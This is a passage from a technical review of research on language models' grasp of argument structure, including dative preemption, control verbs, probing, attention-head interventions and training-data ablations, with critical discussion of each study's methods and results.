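Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?*, reached what sounds like the opposite conclusion, "Causal Evidence for Statistical Preemption in LLMs". They used 120 existing verbs, 80 of them dative, and 14 base models from the GPT-2 (2019), Pythia (2023), LLaMA-2 (2023) and OLMo (2024) families. For each verb they computed the surprisal per word of the unusual pattern minus that of the usual one. They also scored how far the usual pattern dominates in a corpus:

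$$\text{preemption score}=\frac{f_{\text{usual}}+1}{f_{\text{usual}}+f_{\text{unusual}}+2}$$

A verb that occurs 98 times with "to" and never in the double-object pattern scores 0.99, and one that occurs 49 times in each scores 0.5. For LLaMA-2 7B, the surprisal difference was 2.41 bits per word for dative verbs that strongly favor one pattern and 0.33 for those that occur about equally in both. Across the 80 dative verbs, this difference correlated with the DAIS judgements at 0.79.

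| | Bonial and colleagues | Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Verbs | Real and invented | Real only |
| What the model has seen of the verb | For invented verbs, four sentences, none in a dative pattern | Everything in its pretraining text |
| Measure | Choice between the two patterns | Surprisal of the unusual pattern minus that of the usual one |
| Main result | Restrictions hold for most models with real verbs, and weakly or not at all with invented ones | Restrictions with real verbs follow corpus frequencies |

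Like Guo and colleagues, Bonial and colleagues found that most models avoid the double-object pattern with familiar transport verbs. The studies differ only on invented verbs, which Guo and colleagues didn't test. Strict preemption also requires encountering the rival wording, and none of the four sentences about "brulm" included it. The dative test measures whether a model extends a restriction to a new verb in a class, so a model could fail it and still learn each verb's restrictions from experience.

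Guo and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 to test whether models' habits with real verbs come from preemption. When they tripled the usual pattern for ten verbs, the surprisal difference rose by 0.73 bits. When they tripled the unusual pattern instead, it fell by only 0.29 bits. They interpret this asymmetry as a sign that the usual wording suppresses the unusual one, but they concede that the imbalance in the pretraining text might also produce it.

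*Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization* (Wang, Shi and Misra, 2026) points out a more basic problem with the measure, which is that the difference in surprisal can grow even if the model hasn't learned to avoid the unusual sentence. Suppose the unusual sentence has a surprisal of 8 bits per word and the usual one 7, a difference of 1. If extra training on the usual pattern lowers the usual sentence's surprisal to 6.3, the difference grows to 1.7, even though the unusual sentence is no less probable than before.

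Wang and colleagues therefore measured the probability of the unusual sentence alone, and trained small models from scratch on 26 million words of conversation between children and caregivers. They tested sentences such as "Tommy laughed Mary", which the usual wording, "Tommy made Mary laugh", should preempt. For each of six verbs, they trained one set of models without sentences of the "made her laugh" type, and another without an equal number of other uses of the verb. If preemption were at work, removing the usual wording should have made sentences like "Tommy laughed Mary" more probable, but for most of the verbs they became less probable.

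They think the models treat the two wordings as related, since verbs like "boil" occur in both ("boil the water", "get the water to boil"), so an example of one makes the other more likely. When they removed such sentences for all verbs at once, they did find a weak effect in the direction preemption predicts. When they applied Guo and colleagues' measure to their own models, "go", "laugh" and "sneeze" appeared to show preemption after all.

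This is good evidence against reading the surprisal difference as preemption, but weaker evidence that models never preempt. Wang and colleagues removed very few sentences for some verbs, only 15 out of 724 uses for "smile". When words were split into tokens in a more usual way, the effects for "smile" and "sneeze" switched to the direction that preemption predicts. The study also did not test datives, so the case of "donate" remains open. A direct test would show a model an invented verb several times in "brulmed the parcel to Ann", show another invented verb equally often in unrelated patterns, and then measure the probability of "brulmed Ann the parcel" by itself. In a 2024 study by Misra and Kim, models generalised from seeing an invented verb in one dative pattern, but there seem to be no published results of this kind for a leading model of 2025 or 2026.

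## What models represent internally and what they use

Most of the tests so far score only a model's output, so they can't distinguish between two possible causes of a wrong answer. The model may not have represented who did what, or it may have represented this but not used it in its answer. Yao and Koller's probe suggested the second cause for BART, whose encodings contained roles that its formulas got wrong. If the information is already there, a better prompt or a little fine-tuning may be enough to improve the model.

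### Probes, readouts and interventions

A transformer processes a sentence in a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, called the token's hidden state, which the next layer updates. After the last layer, a fixed set of weights called the output map turns a hidden state into a score for every word in the vocabulary.

To build a probe, researchers collect hidden states from many sentences, label each with the right answer, and train a small classifier on some of them while leaving the model unchanged. If the classifier does well on the rest, the hidden states contain information that correlates with the answer. That information may be trivial. If every sentence with "promised" has one label and every sentence with "told" has the other, the classifier only has to recognise the verb. A hidden state also has hundreds or thousands of numbers, so a classifier trained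 on a few dozen sentences can fit chance patterns. Even a real signal may have no effect on what the model writes. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (Lu, Wang and Huang, 2026) cites a 2025 finding by Agarwal and colleagues that scores on syntactic probes don't reliably predict how models do on targeted grammar tests.

Instead of training a classifier, researchers can apply the model's own output map to an earlier layer and check which candidate word scores higher. Success can't then be due to classifier training, but failure is ambiguous. Training fits the output map only to the last layer, and an earlier layer may hold the same information in a form the map can't convert to word scores.

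Interventions are the most direct test of what information a model uses. While the model is running, researchers can copy a hidden state from one sentence into another (patching), shift it in a chosen direction (steering), or rescale or switch off a component. If the answer changes, the altered state or component affects the answer. However, the intervention may produce a state unlike any the model normally computes, and the answer may change only because this disrupts the model's normal processing.

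### Three measurements on 48 sentences

In "John told Mary to leave", Mary will leave, but in "John promised Mary to leave", John will. The control verb determines the unstated subject of "to leave", which is the object of "tell" (object control) but the subject of "promise" (subject control). The two sentences have the same nouns in the same order, so a model that always picks the noun nearest to the infinitive gets "told" right and "promised" wrong.

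Lu and colleagues wrote 48 such sentences by hand, 16 each in English, Chinese and German, half with subject control and half with object control. They took three measurements on each sentence, always as a choice between the same two nouns.

- Behaviour is whether the model gives the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one. They used two formats, a question ("Who is understood to leave early?") and a choice between two paraphrases marked (A) and (B).
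- The readout applies the output map to each layer. The score is the accuracy of the best layer.
- The probe is a linear classifier that gets the hidden states of the two nouns, the infinitive, or some combination of them. They trained one for every layer and each of five combinations, tested it on one left-out sentence at a time, and again kept the best.

The table gives the percentage of correct choices. The last two columns cover only the subject-control sentences and use one fixed combination, the second noun and the infinitive. They compare a probe whose training sentences included the test sentence's main verb with a probe whose training sentences did not.

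| Model (year) | Behaviour, mean of two formats | Best readout | Best probe | Subject control, new sentence | Subject control, new verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B, base (2025) | 59.4 | 70.8 | 93.8 | 91.7 | 50.0 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, instruction-tuned (2025) | 51.0 | 66.7 | 83.3 | 90.3 | 47.2 |
| Qwen3 14B, instruction-tuned (2025) | 79.2 | 79.2 | 100 | 98.6 | 97.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base (2024) | 57.3 | 68.8 | 81.2 | 91.7 | 25.0 |
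| Llama 3.2 1B, instruction-tuned (2024) | 51.0 | 58.3 | 62.5 | 62.5 | 8.3 |
| Gemma 4 E4B, base (2026) | 56.2 | 60.4 | 60.4 | 61.1 | 15.3 |
| Gemma 4 E4B, instruction-tuned (2026) | 46.9 | 58.3 | 66.7 | 75.0 | 30.6 |

In every model, behaviour is no better than the readout, and the readout is no better than the probe. The gap between behaviour and probe is widest in the small instruction-tuned Qwen3, which answered 25.0% of the subject-control questions correctly while the probe reached 90.3%. The 14B version got 14 of 24 subject-control paraphrases right (58.3%), and the probe got all 24. Lu and colleagues conclude that the models encode who controls the infinitive but fall back on the nearest noun when they answer, and that a larger model doesn't fix this.

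### How much of the gap survives

In the paraphrase example that Lu and colleagues print, option (A) names the main verb's subject and option (B) its object. If the options always come in that order, a model with a slight preference for (B) will score too high on object control and too low on subject control. As a control, they reran the three Qwen3 models with the options in both orders and averaged the results, which removed most of the gap for the 14B model.

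| Model | Paraphrase, object / subject control | Question, object / subject control | Both orders averaged, object / subject control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B, base | 75.0 / 54.2 | 37.5 / 70.8 | 60.4 / 45.8 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, instruction-tuned | 70.8 / 50.0 | 58.3 / 25.0 | 50.0 / 50.0 |
| Qwen3 14B, instruction-tuned | 95.8 / 58.3 | 83.3 / 79.2 | 89.6 / 93.8 |

With the answer options tested in both orders, the 14B model scored 93.8% on subject control, or 95.8% when it had to choose a label instead of a sentence. That is within about two sentences of the probe's perfect score, and above the best readout. Lu and colleagues say they ruled out option position as an explanation, but they cite figures from the 0.6B model, which was at or near chance in both versions. Another scoring method, which they ran in only one order, gave the 14B model 50.0% on subject control. Its answers therefore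 aren't fully stable, but a persistent failure to use what it has encoded isn't the best description of them.

The order of the three measurements also partly results from how they are calculated, because behaviour is an average and the other two are the best of many attempts. If a 16-layer model knew nothing about control and every measurement on the 48 sentences amounted to guessing, its behaviour would average 50%. The best of 16 readouts would typically get about 30 sentences right (62.5%), and the best of 80 probes about 32 (67%). Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the true effect of luck is smaller, but the instruction-tuned models score very close to these levels. Llama scores 51.0% on behaviour, 58.3% on the best readout and 62.5% on the best probe, and Gemma scores 46.9%, 58.3% and 66.7%. Lu and colleagues report 95% confidence intervals 23 to 42 percentage points wide.

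The last column of the first table undermines the claim that the smaller models encode control at all. When the probe was tested on main verbs that were not in its training data, its accuracy on subject control fell to 50.0% or less in all six, because it had mostly learned which verbs go with which label. Accuracy on object control held up in the same test in every model. Lu and colleagues report this plainly and base their stronger claim on the 14B model, where the probe's accuracy stayed at 97.2%.

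Even there, the probe may have detected the class of the main verb rather than the leaver, because all the subject-control sentences have the same label and the verb's class is enough to predict it. All eight German subject-control sentences use "versprach" ("promised"). With that verb held out, the training set still contained English "promised" and its Chinese equivalent, and a large multilingual model may well represent the three words similarly. Passives would make a better test. In "Mary was told by John to leave", the verb is still an object-control verb but the leaver is now the sentence's subject, so a probe that detects only the verb's class would pick the wrong noun.

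Lu and colleagues used steering and patching to try to connect the probe to the output. They steered the small instruction-tuned Qwen3 by pushing its hidden states along the direction the probe uses. None of its 18 wrong answers to subject-control questions changed, however hard they pushed, so the model's answers don't depend on that direction. Patching did have an effect. They copied hidden states from a sentence the model had answered correctly and subtracted the effect of copying from one it had answered wrongly. In the two base models, this helped most at or near the layer where the probe did best (by 24 points in Llama 3.2 1B and 21 in Qwen3 0.6B). In the two instruction-tuned models, it helped most ten layers after the probe's best layer, by 37 points in the small Qwen3 and up to 19 in the 14B one.

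They suggest that instruction tuning delays the point at which the output can use the information. This is an interesting but tentative lead, because the comparison covers only two models of each kind. The 14B model had got only five subject-control questions wrong in that format, so there were few errors to correct. The related claim that instruction tuning harms use more than encoding depends on measuring the declines as percentages rather than points. In the small Qwen3, behavioural performance fell by 8.4 points and probe performance by 10.5. In the 1B Llama, probe performance fell more by either measure.

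None of the seven models is near the frontier. Probing requires a model's weights, which the leading companies don't release, but the behavioural half of the test needs only a prompt. There seem to be no published results on control verbs for leading commercial models of 2025 or 2026.

### Errors in the opposite direction

If models defaulted to the nearest noun, they should do worse on "promise" than on "tell", as children do. Carol Chomsky found in 1969 that children aged five to ten often think Joe is the caller in "Cole promised Joe to call", and she proposed that they pick the closest noun. Michael Maratsos tested passives in 1974 and found that children correctly chose Joe in "Joe was told by Cole to call", even though Cole is closer to "call". Children seem to pick the person being told or promised something, wherever that person appears in the sentence.

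Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme (2022), in *The Curious Case of Control*, tested eight language models on the same kinds of sentence, with questions such as "Who called, Cole or Joe?" They used nine object-control verbs, two subject-control verbs ("promise" and "threaten") and every ordering of the names. The models fell into three groups.

| Models (year) | "Cole told Joe to call" | "Joe was told by Cole to call" | "Cole promised Joe to call" | Rule that fits the answers |
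|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 1.3B and 2.7B, GPT-J 6B, Jurassic Jumbo (2021) | Worse | Better | Better | Pick the first name |
| T5 tuned for question answering (2020), T0pp (2021) | Better | Better | Worse | Pick the person told or promised, as children do |
| GPT-3 Davinci (2020), Jurassic Large (2021) | Well above chance | Worse | Best | Pick the second name after "tell" |

Six of the eight models did better on subject control than on ordinary object control, the reverse of what Lu and colleagues describe. Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme found this surprising because object control is much more common. In a million sentences of web text of the kind used for training, they counted 10,435 object-control sentences and 209 subject-control ones.

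That count includes only sentences with an object between the two verbs. English also has many sentences like "Cole wanted to call" and "Cole tried to call", in which the main verb's subject does the calling. A model that had learned mostly from those would treat the main verb's subject as the subject of the infinitive, which is correct for "promise" but wrong for "tell". Nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

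The test format also has a large effect. Lu and colleagues tested base Qwen3 0.6B on the same 48 sentences using questions and paraphrases. With questions it did better on subject control (70.8% against 37.5%), and with paraphrases it did better on object control (75.0% against 54.2%). After instruction tuning it did better on object control in both formats. T5 and T0pp, the two models that behaved like children, had also been trained to answer questions, so such training may push a model towards choosing the person told or promised. But these two also differ from the other six models in architecture. Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme also mention a 2022 experiment that tested whether GPT-2 chose a reflexive pronoun ("himself", "herself") to match the right person. GPT-2 had not been trained to answer questions, yet it did well on object control and badly on "promise" sentences.

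As in CxMP, a lopsided pair of scores therefore says little about what a model has encoded unless the two are averaged.

Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme also changed the prompt. Before the real question they inserted solved ones about the main clause, such as who was told to come and who did the telling. These don't give away the answer, but they make the roles more prominent. GPT-3 rose from 78% to 99% on ordinary object control. The models that had picked the first name improved on object control and got worse on passives and subject control, where the first name is right. Role information was thus available to these models and could change their answers, though it didn't reliably lead them to correct ones. (In passives, GPT-3 stopped producing any usable answer after the extra questions. The researchers left unusable answers out of their scores in general, which may flatter some of the models.)

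### Crossing dependencies in Dutch

Dutch control sentences can nest, which puts several nouns before the verbs. Dutch also has verb raising, as in "de docent ziet de student de hond de oefeningen leren eten". Word for word this is "the teacher sees the student the dog the exercises teach eat", meaning that the teacher sees the student teach the dog to eat the exercises. The student is the subject of "teach" and the dog is the subject of "eat", so lines drawn from each noun to its verb would cross.

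Kogkalidis and Wijnholds (2022), in *Discontinuous Constituency and BERT*, trained probes on BERTje and RobBERT, Dutch counterparts of BERT and RoBERTa, to pick each verb's subject from the noun phrases in a sentence. They trained the probes on 10,000 sentences from a hand-annotated corpus of written Dutch and tested them on sentences generated from two small grammars, one for nested control and one for verb raising. The last two columns show accuracy after the researchers fine-tuned each model and its probe together on one generated sentence per structure (307 for control and 30 for raising).

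| Model (year) | Ordinary corpus | Nested control | Verb raising | Control, after fine-tuning | Raising, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTje (2019) | 97.6% | 48.0% | 43.1% | 92.4% | 68.5% |
| RobBERT (2020) | 92.5% | 40.6% | 29.2% | 61.6% | 36.7% |

The probe almost always found the subject of the main verb, but it did much worse on infinitives. Even in the simplest control sentences, with one infinitive and no nesting, BERTje's probe chose the infinitive's subject correctly only 43.1% of the time. BERTje's accuracy was similar on subject control (34.4%) and object control (36.1%), while RobBERT did better on object control (37.8%) than on subject control (18.7%). When the researchers changed only the words in a structure, the probe kept to its most common choice in about two thirds of cases, so it wasn't applying a fixed wrong rule. The exception was RobBERT on verb raising,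 where the probe tended to choose the noun directly before the infinitive.

Kogkalidis and Wijnholds conclude that neither model has learned these dependencies, but the probe could also be at fault. It was trained on ordinary sentences, where an infinitive's subject is usually easy to find, and may have learned a cue that works there but fails on the generated sentences. BERTje's recovery to 92.4% fits that explanation but doesn't prove it, because fine-tuning changed both the model and the probe. Retraining only the probe on the same 307 sentences, with BERTje frozen, would have shown how much of the recovery came from the probe.

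Probe scores can overstate what a model has encoded, as happened with the verb-spotting probes in the six small models, or understate it.

### Agents and patients in hidden states and attention

Interpreting control verbs is a special case of working out who did what in a sentence. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* tests whether hidden states reflect this for ordinary sentences in BERT (2018), GPT-2 (2019), Llama 2 7B and Persimmon 8B (both 2023). The researchers took 94 sentences like "The lawyer saved the author" and measured how similar each one's hidden states were to those of a passive with the same meaning ("The author was saved by the lawyer") and an active sentence with the roles swapped ("The author saved the lawyer").

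In all four models, the swapped sentence was closer to the original than the passive was. A group of 120 students who rated the same kinds of pairs judged the passive more similar to the original. However, overall similarity can miss information about roles, because it gives every number in the hidden state equal weight and a model might store roles in a few of them.

The researchers therefore trained a linear classifier to judge whether the roles in a pair of sentences matched. The 1,200 sentences described one person giving something to another in 12 structures, from "The man gave the woman the milk" to "It was the woman who the milk was given to by the man". They trained the classifier on ten structures and tested it on the other two. Accuracy was mostly below 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. In the best case, one layer of GPT-2, accuracy ranged from 32% to 99.5% depending on which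 structures they held out.

A linear classifier is poorly suited to judging whether two sentences match. Suppose one number in the hidden state is +1 when the man gives and −1 when the woman does. The classifier's input is the difference between the two sentences' hidden states, which is 0 when the roles match and either +2 or −2 when they don't. No single cut-off separates 0 from both. Unless the sentences always came in a fixed order, the classifier could get a mediocre score even if the hidden states encoded the giver perfectly. Training the classifier to identify the giver would have avoided this problem.

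The same kind of test gave much better results on BERT's attention heads, which set how much each word draws on every other word when its hidden state is updated. The test used the attention weights between the verb and the nouns in each sentence. One head in layer 11 reached 79% accuracy, which barely changed with how different the two structures were (78.4% to 80.1%). In most of the structures, the verb in this head attended more to the giver than to the receiver, and the receiver attended more to the giver than the giver did to the receiver.

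For comparison, about 70% of people rated the matching pair as more similar than the mismatched one, though rating similarity isn't the same as identifying roles. The heads also had an advantage over the hidden states, because the researchers had already located the relevant words for the heads. They tested heads only in BERT, because their method requires a model in which words attend to later words as well as earlier ones. Whether BERT's predictions depend on this head is unknown. If they depended on it only slightly, that would help explain why BERT responds weakly to reversed roles when it predicts a verb.

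### Role information in models of different sizes

Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, asked how much of this information comes from ordinary pretraining. They trained four small models from scratch on Wikipedia text, then taught them to answer questions such as "Who took a walk?" by marking the part of the sentence that contains the answer. In the first condition, they fine-tuned the whole model. In the second, they froze the pretrained layers and trained only the answer-marking component and the word embeddings. The third was the same as the second, except that the frozen layers had random weights. Scores are F1 on the words of the answer.

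| Size of the layers | Random layers, frozen | Pretrained layers, frozen | Fully fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million parameters | 24.2 | 36.4 | 44.6 |
| 3.2 million | 25.3 | 39.6 | 53.3 |
| 18.9 million | 25.5 | 43.6 | 63.8 |
| 56.7 million | 26.1 | 44.7 | 65.8 |

Comparing with random layers is a good safeguard because it shows how much a trained classifier can achieve without pretraining. Pretraining added 12 to 19 points. It supplied 60% of the total improvement in the smallest model but 47% in the largest, because fine-tuning improved more with model size. The trainable embeddings make these results somewhat harder to interpret, since they let the model adapt to the task. When the researchers trained only the embedding of the separator between question and sentence, the advantage over random layers was statistically significant only in the two larger models.

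The researchers also looked for neurons that respond to particular roles, set them to zero before fine-tuning, and measured the effect on questions about that role. Removing "agent" neurons lowered the agent score by 2.9 and 1.9 points in the two smaller models and raised it by 1.9 and 14.4 in the two larger ones. The researchers think that larger models spread the information out, so that such neurons come to interfere. But the scores in this experiment are very low, and each comes from one training run. Before the removal, the largest model had an F1 of only 5.4 on these items, compared with 65.8 on the full task. The shift away from dependence on agent neurons also appeared in GPT-2 (2019) and Pythia (2023) models of up to 410 million parameters, over five runs each, which makes the trend more believable than the individual numbers.

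### Sentence patterns in BERT

Probes for constructions usually succeed. *A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT* (Liu and Wu, 2026) uses 800 sentences from fiction, 200 each of the resultative, caused motion, the ditransitive ("She gave him a book") and the "way" construction. From BERT's second layer onwards, a linear probe identified the construction from the hidden state of almost any word with over 90% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. The four constructions were furthest apart at layer 4, and they differed most in attention to the object.

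Liu and Wu take this as evidence that BERT forms abstract constructions. But they found the sentences by searching for sequences of word classes, so resultatives came with an adjective after the noun, and every "way" sentence contains the word "way". A probe that detects those features will sort the four groups without any information about results or motion. The set has no lookalikes such as "buried scholars alive", which GPT-4o (2024) handled badly in the inference tests. Liu and Wu also report near-chance accuracy at layer 1 for every word, which is hard to believe for the object, because the object is "way" in a quarter of the sentences.

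*Construction Grammar Provides Unique Insight into Neural Language Models* (2023) reviews earlier work, including a 2022 study that tested form and meaning separately. A probe easily distinguished "the more ..., the more ..." sentences from very similar ones that lacked the construction. But when the same models had to apply the construction's meaning, for instance to work out who becomes stronger, none did better than chance. The review also describes an experiment in which researchers put random verbs into sentence patterns and found that RoBERTa's hidden state for the verb moved towards that of a typical verb for the pattern, such as "gave" for the ditransitive. This is better evidence that the model represents meaning than a classifier's accuracy is, because the meaning can't come from the verb itself, but it doesn't show that the model uses the shift.

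### Changing one attention head

Arnold and Gröbner (2025) used intervention in *Steering Prepositional Phrases in Language Models*. In "The carpenter cuts the beam with a ...", the next word can be an instrument ("saw") or a feature of the beam ("notch"), and it determines whether the phrase belongs to the verb or to the noun. They wrote 100 such prompts, each preceded by two sentences that mention both options ("A carpenter has a saw. A beam has a notch."), and gave them to Gemma 2 2B (2024). The model's next word was the instrument 75% of the time, the feature 4%, and some other word 21%.

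They then measured how much each of the model's 208 attention heads directly contributes to the score of one word over the other. A head in the first layer stood out in favour of instruments. Multiplying its value vector by negative numbers, which reverses its contribution rather than removing it, lowered instruments to 33% and raised features to 36%. Other heads had much weaker effects.

This shows that the head influences the choice, which no probe can show. It is less clear whether the head has anything to do with instruments as a role. In the examples Arnold and Gröbner print, the instrument always comes first in the prompt and belongs to the person, so a head that favours the first-mentioned object would produce the same result. Swapping the two introductory sentences would distinguish these explanations. The reversal also raised the share of other words from 21% to 31%, which suggests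 that some of the change is general disruption.

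## Experiments that change the training data

Researchers can test whether a group of training sentences affects a model's failures by training the model twice from the same starting weights and changing only those sentences between the two runs. If the scores differ by more than repeated runs usually do, the change caused the difference. Scores on a finished model can't show this. A model may fail on sentences with "vaporize" because the verb is rare in its training text, but rare verbs also tend to be technical and to appear with unusual nouns, and a correlation between frequency and failure can't separate these explanations. Reversing an attention head shows that the head affects an answer, but not what in the training text made it work that way. McCoy and colleagues changed the training data on a small scale when they added HANS-style pairs to BERT's, as did Moisio and colleagues when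 they added new kinds of noun phrase to COGS.

A fair experiment also needs a control run with the same amount of unrelated text added or removed. Researchers use small models because they have to search the whole corpus and train many copies of the model. The models retrained in the experiments below have about 125 million parameters or fewer, and there seem to be no results of this kind for leading models of 2025 or 2026.

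### Argument structure in BLiMP

In the 2019 *BLiMP* study, every model did poorly on argument structure. People chose the intended sentence in 90.0% of pairs, GPT-2 large (2019) in 78.3%, an LSTM (2018) in 73.2% and Transformer-XL (2019) in 69.5%. A 5-gram model, which uses counts to predict each word from the previous four, got 71.9%, slightly below the LSTM and above Transformer-XL. The researchers were surprised, because a verb is usually right next to its subject and object.

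The category has nine sets of pairs. The last column of the table is for a small GPT-2 trained on 100 million tokens of web text in *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models* (Renduchintala and Bhatia, 2026).

| Acceptable | Unacceptable | People | GPT-2 large (2019) | Small GPT-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| … have toured that art gallery | … have coped that art gallery | 87% | 49% | 84% |
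| Aaron breaks the glass | Aaron appeared the glass | 82% | 68% | 70% |
| … are insulted by Tina's supervisor | … are smiled by Tina's supervisor | 99% | 89% | 89% |
| Most cashiers are disliked | Most cashiers are flirted | 86% | 79% | 90% |
| Amanda was respected by some waitresses | Amanda was respected by some picture | 98% | 77% | 77% |
| Danielle visited Irene | The eye visited Irene | 87% | 80% | 92% |
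| The Lutherans couldn't skate around | The Lutherans couldn't disagree with | 90% | 84% | 74% |
| A screen was fading | A screen was cleaning | 95% | 90% | 57% |
| Some glaciers are vaporizing | Some glaciers are scaring | 86% | 90% | 74% |

The two models have almost the same average (78.3% and 78.5%) but different weaknesses. GPT-2 large was at chance on the first set, where the 5-gram model scored 91%. Without that set, GPT-2 large's average would be about 82%. The small model was close to chance on the fading screen, where GPT-2 large matched people fairly well. A researcher therefore can't tell from an average for "argument structure" what kind of training text might be missing.

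Some items are also doubtful. BLiMP counts "Rose wasn't boasting Mark" as unacceptable because "boast" normally takes no object, but "The spa boasts 10 pools" is fine. Speakers can often use a normally intransitive verb transitively, or the reverse, and the researchers think this makes the category harder for models. This flexibility can't explain the whole gap between models and people, since people judged the same items and still chose the intended sentence nine times out of ten.

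The researchers also retrained the LSTM and Transformer-XL on different amounts of Wikipedia text. Each doubling of the text raised the LSTM's accuracy by about 6 points on reflexive pronouns but by only 0.4 on islands, the parts of a sentence from which a question word can't move. At these rates, the networks would need well over 10²⁰ tokens to match people on the hardest categories, millions of times more than Meta used for Llama 3 (2024). GPT-2 versions with 117 million to 1.6 billion parameters all had about the same overall accuracy. If neither more text nor a larger network helps much, the obvious next thing to change is the mix of text.

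### Adding examples of weak patterns

Renduchintala and Bhatia picked the nine BLiMP sets, out of 67, on which their small GPT-2 scored below 50%. For each set, they replaced 1% of the training text with documents containing the pattern it tests and trained the model again. GPT-OSS 120B, an open model OpenAI released in 2025, wrote the documents. Each prompt gave it a template for the pattern, a genre such as sport or poetry, and a few common words to include, and told it not to mention grammar. The pattern therefore appeared in otherwise ordinary text, with only about 3,000 examples per million tokens. A control run used the same amount of synthetic text without the pattern.

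| Acceptable | Unacceptable | Original | Control | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only those doctors who Karla respects ever conceal many snakes | Those doctors who only Karla respects ever … | 20.9% | 17.0% | 69.4% |
| Every guest was there dancing | There was every guest dancing | 23.4% | 12.6% | 51.8% |
| Martin did find out what every cashier that shouldn't drink wore | Martin did find out that every cashier … | 23.8% | 24.6% | 41.2% |
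| Should Monica ever grin? | Monica should ever grin | 30.8% | 25.2% | 44.2% |
| It's herself who Karen criticized | It's herself who criticized Karen | 37.2% | 44.7% | 78.9% |
| Who have many women's touring Spain embarrassed | Who have many women's touring embarrassed Spain | 40.4% | 31.3% | 52.2% |
| David would cure what snake? | What would David cure snake? | 45.3% | 44.6% | 63.2% |
| What lights could Spain sell and Andrea discover? | What could Spain sell lights and Andrea discover? | 46.5% | 40.7% | 62.4% |
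| A lot of actresses that thought about Alice healed themselves | … healed herself | 49.0% | 50.4% | 46.0% |

Eight of the nine scores rose, the first by 48.5 points. Renduchintala and Bhatia conclude that the model could learn the patterns but had lacked examples. The gains are large, but only four took the model clearly above chance. Renduchintala and Bhatia report one score per condition, and the control differs from the original by as much as 10.8 points, so the two smallest gains, of 12 and 13 points, are uncertain.

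Adding about 30 examples to the training data raised the score on pairs like "It's herself who Karen criticized" to 72.3%. Llama 3 70B (2024) scored 49.6% on the same pairs after training on over 15 trillion tokens, so a large amount of training text doesn't by itself have the same effect. But in this template, a noun phrase comes right after "It's herself who" in the acceptable sentence, and a verb comes there in the unacceptable one. A model that learned only this difference would pass without knowing whom "herself" refers to. Testing the same contrast in a sentence frame that the added examples don't use would show whether the model had learned anything more.

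The pattern about the actresses was the one that did not improve. The pronoun has to match "actresses", but "Alice" is nearer, and Renduchintala and Bhatia suspect that the distance and the distractor make it hard. No short sequence of words reveals the answer. The same is true of the sentence about the cashier, where the model has to detect across a whole clause that "wore" has no object. Its score on that sentence remained well below chance.

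None of the nine sets belongs to BLiMP's argument-structure category, although two of them depend on what a verb's object is. The added text hardly changed scores on the argument-structure sets. On the fading-screen set, the nine retrained models scored between 57.4% and 60.7%, compared with 61.0% for the control. The study is good evidence that a scarcity of examples explains some grammatical failures, but it doesn't test whether scarcity explains failures on argument structure.

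For such a test, researchers would instead have to add examples for some verbs and test on others, as Mackintosh and colleagues did when they fine-tuned models on constructions. Whether a verb can appear in "The screen was fading" is partly a fact about that verb, so adding sentences with "fade" may teach the model about "fade" but not about "clean".

### A rare construction and its relatives

Models can also learn about a pattern from sentences that don't contain it. *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* (2024) distinguishes sentences with the same structure and words as the test sentences, sentences with the same structure but different words, and sentences that differ in both but still reveal the relevant feature.

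Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, looked for such indirect evidence using phrases like "a beautiful five days". The phrase is odd because "a" normally goes with a singular noun, and an adjective normally follows the number. They found 2,448 examples in a corpus of 100 million words and trained models with and without them. A model got a test item right only if it preferred the correct phrase to each of four faulty versions: "a five beautiful days", "beautiful five days", "a five days" and "a beautiful days". A model that guessed would get (1/2)⁴, or 6.25%, of the items right.

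The models scored around 70% when trained with the examples and 47% without them. To find out what explained the 47%, Misra and Mahowald also removed related phrases that are more common. Removing text that treats a quantity as one thing, such as "6 months is a long time" and "a few plums", made the unseen phrase considerably less probable. The loss of a much larger random sample of text did not explain this result. Removing phrases like "the usual forty dollars fine" had almost no effect. Removing the related phrases mattered much less when the training data kept the original examples.

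One of the largest effects, however, came from evening out how often adjectives and numbers follow "a". In the corpus, adjectives follow "a" about 15 times as often as numbers do. This imbalance alone favours "a beautiful five days" over two of the four wrong versions, so the 47% probably reflects both what the model learned about quantities and a preference for certain word pairs. Varied examples also helped more than repetitive ones, which fits what Moisio and colleagues found about type diversity.

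### Dative preferences without datives

*Both Direct and Indirect Evidence Contribute to Dative Alternation Preferences* applies the method used on "a beautiful five days", a noun phrase, to the verb "give". English speakers tend to put the shorter participant first, as in "She gave it to the boy who signed up for class", and hardly anyone would put "it" at the end. The researchers trained models on 88 million words containing 66,822 datives and measured how strongly the relative length of the two participants affected the choice of pattern. In the table, a more negative correlation means a stronger preference for putting the shorter one first.

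| What the researchers did to the datives | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Left them alone | −0.43 |
| Included each one in both patterns | −0.33 |
| Removed them | −0.24 |
| Also removed similar sentences, such as "Jack sprayed the wall with the paint" | −0.22 |
| Switched each one to the other pattern | 0.03 |

A bit more than half of the preference thus survived with no datives in training. The researchers used a parser to find the datives, and a hand check of 4,000 sentences it had marked as dative-free found one that it had missed. They added some switched datives to cancel out any others. The rest of English also tends to put short phrases first, so they next reordered the phrases in every remaining sentence. The dative preference weakened when the order was random, and it reversed when long phrases came first and each phrase ended with its main word.

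Without datives in training, a preference about length remained. The experiment doesn't show that a model trained this way would know that "give" takes a receiver, or that "donate" is not usually used in the double-object pattern. The results for living and non-living participants are less clear. There was no significant overall preference for putting the living one first. Preferences did appear for individual verbs, such as "write me a letter" and "leave it to me", and these were similar with and without datives in training. The researchers leave open where these preferences come from.

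### Tracing which sentences matter

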